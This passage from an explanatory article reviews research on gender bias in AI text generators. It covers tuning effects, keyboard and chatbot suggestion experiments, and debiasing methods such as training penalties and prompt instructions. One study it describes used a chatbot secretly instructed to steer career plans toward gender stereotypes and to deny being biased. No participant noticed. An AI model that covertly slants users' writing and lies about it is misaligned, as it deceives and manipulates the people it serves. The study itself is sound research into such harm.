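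The result also depended on the prompt stating a gender. When Gadhia and colleagues let the fully tuned model choose the gender, it wrote about 0.2 standard deviations more positively about the men it invented than about the women. This comparison is weaker, since a model may choose a man for one kind of story and a woman for another.

Tuning also made women appear more often. The odds that the model would make the worker a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after fine-tuning and 3.1 times in the final version. If the base model had chosen women half the time, the final version would have chosen them about 76% of the time. Thaler and colleagues found a similar shift in the older OLMo, whose final version overrepresented women in most occupations. In *SPAGBias* (2026), Llama 3 8B associated every place tested more with men before tuning, but associated some of them more with women afterwards.

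The tuning data doesn't obviously explain this. The fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3 contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of occupations lean male. For the older OLMo, Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers leaned male by 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. Training on such pairs might teach a model to mention women more, but it wouldn't obviously teach the model to mention women more than men.

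Another way to look for a shared preference is to test reward models, programs that learn from preference data to score answers so that developers don't need a person to judge each one. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers five of them, trained on partly overlapping data. The five did not all favor the same gender when scoring sentences about people at work, and adding an instruction to the prompt changed between 9% and 32% of their choices. If the data contained a strong general preference for women, the models should have agreed more. But the test concerned which gender suits a sentence, and judges could prefer kinder stories about women without preferring women for any particular job.

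## Do slanted suggestions change what people write?

Slanted suggestions can change what people write, but writers usually adopt only part of the slant and sometimes ignore it altogether. The evidence comes from five experiments, only one of which involved creative writing, in the form of short stories. The others covered restaurant reviews, job evaluations, career plans and reviews of a business idea.

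### Positive phrases, positive reviews

The most direct test of tone did not examine gender. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones, two about above-average visits and two about below-average ones. The keyboard showed three suggested words, each with a preview of the phrase that would follow, and people could insert the phrase word by word by tapping repeatedly. The phrases leaned positive for half of the reviews and negative for the other half.

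The software created the slant by generating 400 candidate phrases at each point and using a classifier to find those that sounded most like a five-star or one-star review. It could replace a likely phrase with a more slanted one only if the new phrase was at least about a third as likely. People in pilot tests had ignored suggestions that seemed irrelevant, so a stronger slant might have had less effect.

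On a scale from −1 to +1, Google's sentiment service gave the positive phrases an average score of 0.23 and the "negative" ones 0.07, so even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. The difference is 8% of the scale, about twice the largest gap between women and men in most tests of text generators.

Three raters then scored the positive content of each sentence in the reviews from 0 (none) to 2 (clearly positive). Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, or about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star for the restaurant. The raters scored negative content separately, and it did not change significantly.

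Arnold and colleagues conclude that positive suggestions make positive writing more positive. But the experiment had no group that saw neutral suggestions or no suggestions, so the negative suggestions may instead have made the reviews less positive. The positive suggestions did not score significantly higher for positivity than those the same software produced before the researchers slanted it. The result is good evidence that the tone of suggestions affects the tone of what people write, but it doesn't show whether the positive suggestions, the negative ones or both caused the difference.

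Slanted suggestions could change what people write in several ways. A writer can insert the suggested words unchanged, write about a topic that a phrase brings to mind, or treat the phrases as examples of the expected tone. In the last two cases, the tone can spread to sentences that contain no suggested words, so counting accepted suggestions would understate their influence.

The participants also left more favourable comments about the positive phrases. A developer who relies on user satisfaction to catch a slant may therefore miss it, because users may like the slanted version better. Some participants, however, noticed that the suggestions didn't match what they wanted to write. The questions about good and bad visits may also have led participants to guess that the researchers were interested in tone.

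Phrases carry more tone than single words. In a separate test, Arnold and colleagues trained a keyboard on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating. At the start of a sentence, people judged the suggested phrase more positive than what the reviewer had actually written in 164 of 263 cases. There was no clear difference for single words. A poetry tool that suggests whole lines could therefore influence tone more than a phone keyboard does, particularly since its suggestions appear just as the writer is deciding what comes next.

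### Stories about doctors, detectives and presidents

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested whether suggestions could change the gender of characters in stories. Their 414 participants each used a phone to continue seven story openings, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Up to three suggested next words at a time appeared for 340 participants, and the other 74 wrote without suggestions.

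For each story, the researchers randomly chose whether to instruct Llama 2 to suggest text that followed a stereotype (a male doctor) or went against it (a female doctor). For two openings about a wedding, the stereotypical spouse was of the opposite sex. Another model then labelled the characters in the 2,865 finished stories, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers.

The table shows how many times as common the stereotypical gender was as the other one. A value of 1 would mean equal numbers.

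| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's spouse | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's spouse | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Anti-stereotypical suggestions had a large effect, significantly shifting the gender balance for every character except Joe's spouse. The stereotypical gender still remained more common in all five rows, even with suggestions that favored only the other gender. Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference for any character. The large rise for presidents, from 14.7 to 34.3, is based on only three stories with a female president in each group.

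Most writers were already going to make the president a man, so the keyboard's stereotypical suggestions had little room to change what they wrote. The small effect of these suggestions therefore doesn't mean that people aren't influenced by them.

The anti-stereotypical suggestions fell short partly because people wrote much of the text themselves. The median participant with suggestions typed or edited 54.7% of the words and took the other 45% or so from the suggestions. But 28.5% of participants with suggestions took more than 90% of a story's words from them, which triggered a warning from the software.

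Writers were also less likely to accept suggestions that went against the stereotype. They accepted words that would make the detective's partner a woman significantly less often than words that would make the partner a man. The gap was nearly half a standard deviation, or at most about 24 percentage points for a yes-or-no choice. It was almost as large for presidents, and smaller but still significant for doctors.

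Among partners whose gender was clear, 9% were women when the keyboard suggested men and 42% when it suggested women. Baumler and Daumé drew a straight line between these results and estimated that a keyboard suggesting women half the time would still lead to only about 25.5% women, slightly below the real share among American detectives, 26.3%. Nobody has tested such a keyboard, and writers might behave differently if "he" and "she" appeared side by side.

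People's expectations of a character also mattered in subtler ways. One version of the detective story introduced the partner as trustworthy and another as untrustworthy. Without suggestions, people made the trustworthy partner a woman more often than the untrustworthy one, in line with a common stereotype. Suggesting a woman had a clear effect on the partner's gender only when the partner was untrustworthy.

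The suggestions about presidents show that writers can accept part of a slant and reject the rest. The keyboard suggested a threatening president for 162 stories, but only 8 of those stories had one, about the same rate as in the others. When the keyboard suggested a threatening female president, people wrote about female presidents more often than they did without suggestions, but made them benevolent.

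Participants who reported that their friends saw women as more competent than men wrote more female detectives when the keyboard suggested them. The participants' own gender made no significant difference.

These results come from paid volunteers finishing stories they hadn't chosen to write. Someone with a plot in mind might accept fewer suggestions. Whole-sentence suggestions might have a larger effect than the single words tested here.

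### Different praise in the same tone

A slant can also change what a suggestion praises without changing its tone, as with the adjectives in bedtime stories. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested this on 672 people who compared two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. Their résumés were equally good, with small differences such as yoga for her and soccer for him. Each participant wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory and could request phrases from GPT-4o.

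The phrases for John were always neutral. Those for Jennifer were neutral, stressed her warmth ("social, friendly and approachable") or stressed her competence ("confident in financial analysis"), depending on the group. The software matched the tone of the writer's sentence, so someone criticising Jennifer might get "hesitant to take the lead" in the warmth group and "takes charge too much" in the competence group.

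Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer and seldom edited them, and 39% of the words about her came from the software. When the software suggested competence phrases instead of neutral ones, the share of competence words rose by 3 percentage points, or about five words in a typical evaluation. The share of warmth words fell by 1.8 points, and a sentiment score would probably not have detected most of these changes.

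The participants then judged the applicants with their own evaluations still on the screen:

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Salary offered to Jennifer | Salary offered to John | Chose Jennifer as the more enjoyable colleague | Hired Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | 149 | 41.5% |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | 158 | 39.7% |
| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | 126 | 44.6% |

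Liu and colleagues report that the competence phrases eliminated the salary gap, which was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one. The gap fell from $984 with neutral phrases to $356 with competence phrases. However, the published test results imply a standard error of about $450 for that $628 drop, so chance could explain it.

The effect on perceived competence was also weak. Ratings of Jennifer's technical skill rose by 0.2 on a seven-point scale, not quite a significant change, and ratings of her leadership, experience and confidence did not change reliably. In the competence group, 98 people trusted her to lead a difficult project, compared with 75 in the warmth group, but the competence group didn't differ clearly from the neutral one. The differences in hiring were no larger than chance would produce.

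The clearest effect was that competence phrases lowered ratings of Jennifer's warmth by 0.4 and her friendliness by 0.3, and reduced the number of people who chose her as the colleague they would enjoy working with. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be a backlash against women who don't behave as people expect. A simpler possible explanation is that participants had just written fewer warm things about her and could see the text while they rated her. The study never gave John competence phrases, so it can't show whether they would have had the same effect for him.

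### Career plans with a biased chatbot

A chatbot can have more influence than a keyboard because it can suggest content as well as wording. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a recent graduate, whose short biography came in male and female versions. The students wrote alone, with a neutral chatbot, or with one that was secretly instructed to treat men as natural leaders and women as supportive, suggest stereotypical jobs, and deny being biased.

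The researchers measured agency, the language of ability and achievement, as the share of sentences that a classifier labelled agentic instead of communal. They also checked whether most American workers in the recommended job are the same gender as the graduate.

| Help with writing | Agency, male graduate | Agency, female graduate | Gap | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 45% |
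| Neutral chatbot | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 39% |
| Biased chatbot | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 71% |

The biased chatbot changed students' essays about women but hardly affected those about men. The essays it wrote on its own had the same one-sided slant, with a gap of 0.34 between essays about women and essays about men, compared with 0.02 for the neutral version. The biased chatbot's gap was therefore 0.32 larger than the neutral one's, while the gap in students' essays was 0.21 larger with the biased chatbot than with the neutral one. This suggests that about two-thirds of the slant carried over to the students' essays, but each group had only about 20 essays, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

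The comparison with students who wrote alone is less certain. Their gap was 0.12, and the increase to 0.24 is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The essays about women, considered separately, are better evidence because they were significantly less agentic with the biased chatbot than with no help.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything was unusual about the suggestions, none of the 42 students with the biased chatbot mentioned a bias. Each had seen a biography of only one graduate, so they had no essay about the other gender to compare with. Users of a story or poetry tool usually have no such comparison either.

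This slant was far cruder than one a company would deliberately put into a product. The experiment shows that a strong slant can go unnoticed, but it provides little evidence about a weak one.

### When there was nothing to pass on

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023), 231 students wrote reviews of business plans in German. Of these, 139 received suggested sentences from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, 40 wrote without help, and 52 in a university course received general advice, such as to write shorter sentences. Gender bias did not differ significantly between reviews written with and without suggestions from a language model.

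One of the study's measures compares the words that appear near male terms with those near female terms:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid m)}{P(w \mid f)}$$

Here *P*(*w* | *m*) is the share of words near male terms that are *w*, and *P*(*w* | *f*) is the same share for female terms. If "leader" were 2% of the words near male terms and 1% of those near female terms, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means no association with either gender. The researchers applied this measure and two tests of word and sentence associations to both the suggestions and the reviews.

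None of the tests found bias in the suggestions themselves. Wambsganss and colleagues found it in the numbers that GPT-2 uses to represent words, so a bias inside a model does not always appear in its output. The suggestions may have been unbiased because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been trained further on earlier student reviews that showed no gender bias. The subject may also have contributed, since people reviewing a business plan have little reason to describe women or men.

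The result is reassuring about that particular tool. But the tests found no bias in the suggestions students received, so the result isn't evidence that students resist biased ones.

### What decides whether a slant passes on

How much of a finished text comes from the software sets a rough limit on its direct effect. If every line counts equally, the gap in tone between texts about women and texts about men is:

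$$\text{gap in the text} = a \times \text{gap in accepted lines} + (1 - a) \times \text{gap in the writer's own lines}$$

Here *a* is the share of lines in the finished text that the writer accepted from the tool. If 40% of the lines are suggestions, and suggestions about women are more positive than those about men by 4% of the scale, the finished texts will differ by 1.6% of the scale, provided the writer's own lines don't differ. Suggestions can also influence the lines people write themselves, which would make the total effect larger.

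Users vary a good deal in how often they accept suggestions. In the story experiment, participants with only elementary English overrode the suggestions less than any other group, so a slant would probably affect more of their text. But people who accept more suggestions don't always change their opinions more. In the résumé experiment, people who accepted more phrases about Jennifer were not consistently more likely to hire her or offer her more money.

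A tool can't pass on a difference that its suggestions don't contain, as the German reviews illustrate. Beyond some point, though, a stronger slant may have less effect. Writers mostly rejected the strongly slanted suggestions about threatening presidents, and the restaurant keyboard's designers limited its slant to keep the phrases relevant.

Writers' expectations determine which suggestions they keep, so the finished text can differ by gender even when the suggestions do not. Suppose a poetry tool offers as many cheerful lines as gloomy ones about both women and men. Writers accept half of the cheerful lines about either gender, but they accept 20% of the gloomy lines about women and 40% of those about men. Cheerful lines then make up 71% of the accepted lines about women and 56% of those about men. An audit of the suggestions alone would miss this gap of about 16 percentage points in the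 finished poems.

Writers' expectations can also weaken the effect of a slant, as they did when the keyboard suggested women as presidents. Writers resist a slant less when it agrees with what they already think, but it may also change their text less, because they would have written something similar anyway. The career plans suggest that such a slant can still have an effect. Students who wrote alone already described the women as less agentic, and the biased chatbot apparently made the descriptions even less agentic.

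### The missing experiment on tone and gender

None of these experiments used a creative tool to give writers gloomier suggestions for one gender than for the other and then compared the tone of what they wrote. The restaurant study varied the tone of suggestions but not gender, and the other experiments with slanted suggestions mainly varied jobs, traits or a character's gender.

One of Baumler and Daumé's story openings introduced a teacher as either "Mr. Brown" or "Mrs. Brown", and the keyboard offered suggestions meant to make the teacher either likable or repellent. Suggestions of a repellent teacher did not significantly increase the number of repellent teachers of either gender, and likable teachers remained more common throughout. Suggestions of a likable teacher may have made Mr. Brown likable slightly more often, but they had no clear effect on Mrs. Brown, perhaps because writers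 tended to make her likable anyway.

Participants' use of the keyboard also varied with the teacher's gender. They took a larger share of their words from the suggestions when these favoured Mrs. Brown than when they were hostile to her, and the reverse was true for Mr. Brown. Both differences were tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Of the particular words that made a teacher likable or repellent, participants preferred the likable ones for both teachers.

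Baumler and Daumé also scored the sentiment of stories about a student called Abby or John. When people had suggestions, they wrote more positive stories about Abby than about John. There was no such gap in the stories written without suggestions, and Baumler and Daumé conclude that the suggestions widened the gap. But only 74 of these stories were written without suggestions, too few to measure a small gap. The difference between the gaps with and without suggestions is only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. There was no significant sentiment gap in the stories about the teacher or in those about a speaker at a town hall meeting.

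The same caution applies to agency. When writers had suggestions, they made the town hall speaker significantly more agentic as Thomas than as Rebecca, which Baumler and Daumé take as a sign that the model's bias may carry over into the text. But the gap calculated from the published figures is about 0.42 standard deviations both with and without suggestions, so it seems to come from the writers.

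A proper test would have people write about a woman or a man, with either slanted or balanced suggestions, to separate the tool's effect from the writers' own habits. If the effect on tone is proportional to the slant and as strong as in the restaurant reviews, a realistic slant of 4% of the scale would change the gap between texts about women and men by about 0.19 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a study would need roughly 900 texts in each of the four groups, or about 3,600 in all, compared with 152 in the restaurant study.

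## Can the gap be removed, and should it be?

Developers can shrink a sentiment gap by retraining the model, but a strong correction also makes the text less relevant to the prompt. Instructions in the prompt take less work than retraining but are less reliable, and a model that avoids gender may leave women out. A gap of zero may not be the right goal, because equal scores can hide different stereotypes and some poems are sad for good reason.

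### Training the gap away

Huang and colleagues wanted to train a model to write continuations with similar sentiment scores for both prompts in a counterfactual pair. Measuring the scores directly would have taken far too long, because it required generating many continuations for every passage in the training text. They instead compared the internal vectors that the model computes from each prompt. These vectors determine how likely each continuation is, so if two prompts have similar vectors, their continuations should be similar too.

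One of their two penalties, embedding regularization, compares the vectors directly. The software takes a passage that ends in a demographic term, makes a copy with that term swapped, and averages the vectors from the model's last two layers for each version. The penalty is the cosine distance between the two averages:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\bar{h}(x)^\mathsf{T} \, \bar{h}(\tilde{x})}{\lVert \bar{h}(x) \rVert \, \lVert \bar{h}(\tilde{x}) \rVert}$$

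Here *x* is the original passage, *x* with a tilde is the swapped copy, and *h* with a bar is the average vector. The top of the fraction is the dot product of the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The distance is 0 when both vectors point in the same direction.

The other penalty, sentiment regularization, passes both vectors through a small sentiment classifier and compares the classifier's values. Suppose a vector had only two numbers, one for how cheerful the coming text will be and one for how much it will concern food. The embedding penalty would make the baker's and the accountant's vectors more similar in both numbers. The sentiment penalty would ideally affect only the first, so text about the baker could still concern food more than text about the accountant.

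Training has three steps. The model first learns to predict text as usual. The classifier then learns from sentences that Google's sentiment service rates as strongly positive or negative, about 29 million of them for the news model. Finally, the model trains further on passages that contain the demographic terms, with this combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(x) + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{fairness}}$$

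The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next word, the second is one of the two penalties, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The news model's ordinary loss was about 2.9. If the penalty is 0.02, a λ of 10 adds 0.2 to the loss, but a λ of 1,000 adds 20, so training then goes mostly toward reducing the penalty.

People checked the result by rating 50 sentences per prompt from the original model and from one trained with the sentiment penalty. The distance between continuations about a designer and an accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056, roughly what chance alone would produce with so few sentences. For Libya and Iceland, it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These are large improvements, but they come from only two pairs of prompts, neither about gender. Automatic scores also showed smaller distances for female and male names, though those distances were small to begin with.

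Reducing the gap makes the continuations fit the prompt less well. Huang and colleagues used software to rate how similar each continuation was in meaning to its prompt, and calculated the share that scored above 0.4. After "My friend is a baker, and we", a continuation about baking a cake from scratch just passed, while one about being crazy about "the juicier things in life" did not. The table gives these shares for the news model. The last column is the share of continuations that mention the demographic term.

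| Penalty | λ | Similar to prompt, occupations | Similar to prompt, names | Mentions the term, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9% | 14.3% | 28.0% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 14.5% | 14.6% | 28.1% |
| Sentiment | 100 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 24.8% |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 8.4% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Embedding | 1 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 28.5% |
| Embedding | 10 | 7.3% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Embedding | 100 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 11.4% |

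At the strongest sentiment penalty, the share of relevant continuations fell from 17.9% to 8.4% for occupations and by a third for names. A mild penalty did not reduce relevance for names. Scores on a standard test of how well the model predicts text hardly changed at any penalty strength, so a developer who ran only that test would miss the drop in relevance.

With the embedding penalty at an extreme setting (λ = 1,000), the model continued sentences about a new job as a sheriff and a new job as a designer with the same opening words, "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". The sentiment gap is practically zero because the model has learned to ignore the occupation. The sentiment penalty kept more continuations relevant for the same reduction in bias.

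Both penalties require access to the model's internals and a list of terms to swap. The sentiment penalty also depends on its classifier, so it could leave a gap that the classifier misses.

Sheng and Uthus used style transfer to make the training poems more cheerful. They point out that with a retriever, a developer could rewrite the suggestions instead. That would avoid retraining the ranking software, but the tool would have to store a rewritten copy of every line or make users wait while it rewrote the lines they asked for.

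### Asking for fairness in the prompt

Anyone can add an instruction to a prompt, including a company that rents its chatbot from someone else. The results are mixed.

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested an instruction to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B wrote biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters about people of different genders and races. A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. For each group, Wan and Chang subtracted the share of communal sentences from the share of agentic ones. The bias score was the variance of these differences across groups.

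Overall bias rose in five of the nine combinations of model and text type. But that figure averages gender, race and the two combined. Gender bias alone fell in seven of the nine:

| Model | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.1 → 29.6 | 22.3 → 15.5 | 43.6 → 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 → 19.0 | 36.6 → 122.5 | 59.1 → 69.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.1 → 34.7 | 68.3 → 10.8 | 44.9 → 23.7 |

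Mistral's professor reviews are the worst case. They were more agentic for Black men than for Black women, by 8 percentage points without the instruction and 18 with it.

A lower score doesn't always mean fairer text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reviews of white professors went from favouring men by 5.6 points to favouring women by 16.8, and its reviews of Black professors also shifted towards women. Its gender score still fell, probably because gaps in the opposite direction for other races cancelled these out. Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not understand what fairness means in this kind of language. This is plausible because the instruction names a technical concept and the models are small or old by current standards.

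A more concrete instruction has worked better in stories, at least for balancing the number of women and men. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write 24 very short stories about people in each of 25 occupational groups. They compared a plain prompt with one that asked for an "equal and balanced" mix of genders and ethnicities. In a further version, they showed the model the mix of characters in its first batch, asked it to explain the result, and added the explanation to the next prompt. The table shows how many of the 25 groups got exactly 12 women and 12 men.

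| Model | Plain prompt | "Equal and balanced" | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

The simple request improved results for all three models, though only barely for GPT-4 Turbo. Adding the explanation improved Claude's results further, but GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than with the plain prompt. However, the prompt with the explanation also asked for gender balance within each ethnic group, a harder task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

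The imbalances were small to begin with. Women made up 51.5% of each model's characters with the plain prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo's 53.8% with the explanation is about 13 women in a batch of 24. The method also relies on batches. When someone asks for a single story about an engineer, an instruction to be balanced doesn't determine the engineer's gender.

Neither study measured sentiment, so neither shows whether an instruction would close a gap in tone. For children's stories, Masoudian and colleagues found that pairing a stereotypically masculine trait with a feminine one can offset the slant in the characters' gender. But this changes what the user asked for, since a request for a brave hero becomes one for a hero who is both brave and caring.

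### Leaving gender out

A model can also avoid the problem by not giving a character a gender. *Neutrality Bites*, which researchers at the University of Washington presented in June 2026, argues that this is a poor solution.

The study gave six models the start of a story about a talking animal, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and asked for up to three sentences. The prompts used seven animals and four settings (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store). Each model wrote 50 stories for every combination of animal and setting at each of two or three levels of randomness, which made 23,800 stories in total. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own in a check of 200 stories.

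Masculine characters appeared in 40.6% of the stories and feminine ones in 2.2% (513 stories). In the other 57.2%, the model called the animal "it" or repeated a phrase like "the bear". Only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story. Masculine characters appeared in 39.9% of their stories and feminine ones in 13.4%. The survey used only the river setting, so the table includes a separate row for the models' river stories.

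| Writer | No gender | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| All models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 11 |
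| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 3 |

With the same setting, the models wrote about feminine animals roughly a fifth as often as people did, and about masculine animals only somewhat less often. Gender depended heavily on the kind of animal. More than half of the feminine characters were cats, and only 8 of the 3,400 bears were feminine. The setting and the level of randomness made little difference.

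The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, and argue that relying on neutrality can make the bias worse. The data clearly show that feminine characters are nearly absent, but neutrality's role in this is uncertain. OLMo avoided gender most often, yet had the most even balance among the animals it gendered. Gemini and GPT-5.1 avoided it least and had some of the most lopsided results. Showing that avoidance causes the imbalance would require comparing versions of the same model with and without training to avoid gender.

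The finding still matters for sentiment. A tool that rarely writes about women could pass an audit of tone alone if its few texts about them had the same average score as its texts about men. The researchers recommend spreading genders more evenly across characters, with gender-neutral characters as one of several options.

### A widow and a widower

The choice of method depends on what a fair tool should do. Suppose one user asks for a short poem about a widow opening her husband's wardrobe, and another asks for the same poem about a widower opening his wife's. Over many runs, the poems about the widow average −0.4 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, and those about the widower average −0.2. The table shows how these invented scores would change under two possible aims.

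| Aim | Widow | Widower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool alone | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal sentiment for every group | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Less negative text for all | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

**Equal sentiment.** Neither user said how the bereaved person feels, so the gloomier text about the widow comes from the tool. Equal sentiment is the easiest aim to enforce because a developer can measure the gap and train the model to reduce it.

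But equal scores can hide different stereotypes, which is why Sheng and Uthus rejected this aim. The poems might portray the widow as helpless and the widower as unable to cook, yet receive the same score. A tool could also equalize the scores by making the widower's poems gloomier, or by describing the wardrobe instead of its owner. Huang and colleagues say it is difficult to specify what fair behaviour should be, and they offer their method for use once someone else has decided.

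For the poetry tool, Sheng and Uthus chose to aim for less negative text about everyone. This can help even when a tool is equally harsh about all groups, which equal scores would not fix. Developers also don't have to decide which groups to compare, a choice that is simple for widows and widowers but not for 25 nationalities.

A poem about a dead husband's clothes should probably be sad, so a tool that keeps steering towards consolation is worse at its job, and in this example the widow's poems are still the gloomier ones. Sheng and Uthus also acknowledge that a positive line could be a problem when it follows something hateful the user has written about a group. If the user writes that the neighbours drove the widow out of the village, a happy next line could read as approval.

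One view is that writers should be free to ask for what they want, and the tool should follow the request even if that means treating the two people differently. If a user sets the poem in a village where widows lose their homes and widowers keep theirs, the widow's poem ought to be bleaker, and making the two poems' sentiment scores match would spoil it. Writers can also correct a tone they don't like.

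Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) give some support for that last point in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 80 questions in each of six emotions, such as naming the capital of France with disgust. A classifier then judged which emotion each answer expressed. On a scale where 1 means every answer matched the requested emotion, a plain instruction scored 0.74, and adding a few examples written by a person raised this to 0.79. The model could usually change its tone on request, and a newer one would probably do better, though the answers weren't poems.

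Relying on the writer to set the tone is difficult because many requests don't specify one, so the tool has to choose. When Sahler and Jentzsch didn't specify an emotion, 21 of the 40 answers to open-ended questions were joyful and 17 were neutral. Users who don't ask for something else get that default, and the keyboard experiments suggest that they won't fully correct a slant in it. Context is also a loose justification for a tone, since a tool that has learned to associate widows with misery could treat the word "widow" itself as a reason for gloom.

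The standard that Muthukumarana and colleagues propose for bedtime stories could limit that excuse. Applied to the poems, it means that swapping the widower for a widow shouldn't narrow the range of outcomes. The tool fails if some widowers sell the suits, learn to dance and fall in love again while the widows only weep, even if a few very negative poems about other widowers make the average scores equal.

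The most sensible aim seems to be a creative tool that doesn't infer mood or plot from a person's gender but still lets the writer choose them. One way to test this is to request poems about a widow and a widower without specifying a tone, and check that they cover a similar range of moods and plots. The tool should also be as willing to write a bitter poem about the widow as about the widower when asked for one.

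However, the range of plots is harder to measure than a sentiment gap, because word counts can miss what the characters do.

### Can fairness widen the range of stories?

Some researchers in computational creativity, the study of software that produces creative work, think fairness could improve stories. In *Fairness as a Creative Resource*, Rabonato and Berton argue that a model tends by default to follow the most common patterns in its training text. An instruction to consider justice and diversity pushes it away from those patterns, much as a strict verse form can push a poet towards an unexpected word. Fairness would then be a source of new characters and plots as well as a way to remove bad ones.

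They tried this with three pairs of prompts on the free version of Claude. One prompt in each pair asked for a short story, such as one about an ordinary person who discovers time travel. The other added that the story "should show concern for justice and diversity". The table shows the results for each pair, with the plain prompt first.

| Story | Words | Named characters | Vocabulary score | References to identity or culture |
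|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time traveller | 597 → 617 | 1 → 3 | 176.5 → 183.6 | 0 → 5 |
| Child with a mysterious object | 364 → 528 | 2 → 3 | 135.5 → 152.9 | 1 → 5 |
| Party in an unfamiliar place | 464 → 551 | 1 → 6 | 146.7 → 169.6 | 1 → 14 |

All three stories became longer, included more people and used a more varied vocabulary. The vocabulary score measures how many words a text typically runs before it becomes repetitive, so a higher score means more variety.

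Each prompt had only one story, so any of these differences could be due to chance, and nobody rated whether the new stories were better. The last column mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. Rabonato and Berton present the results as preliminary. They cite an opposing view from Róisín Loughran, who argues that bias, in the broad sense of having preferences, may be essential to creativity. A writer with no preferences would have little reason to choose one story over another.

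The pilot also measures variety within each story, but a fairer tool needs variety across stories. The revised time-travel story added inequality and community action, and the revised story about the child added gentrification and historical injustice. If the same instruction gave thousands of users stories on these themes, each story might have a richer cast while the stories became more alike. Testing the argument properly would take hundreds of stories per prompt, with readers judging both how good the stories are and how much they differ from one another.
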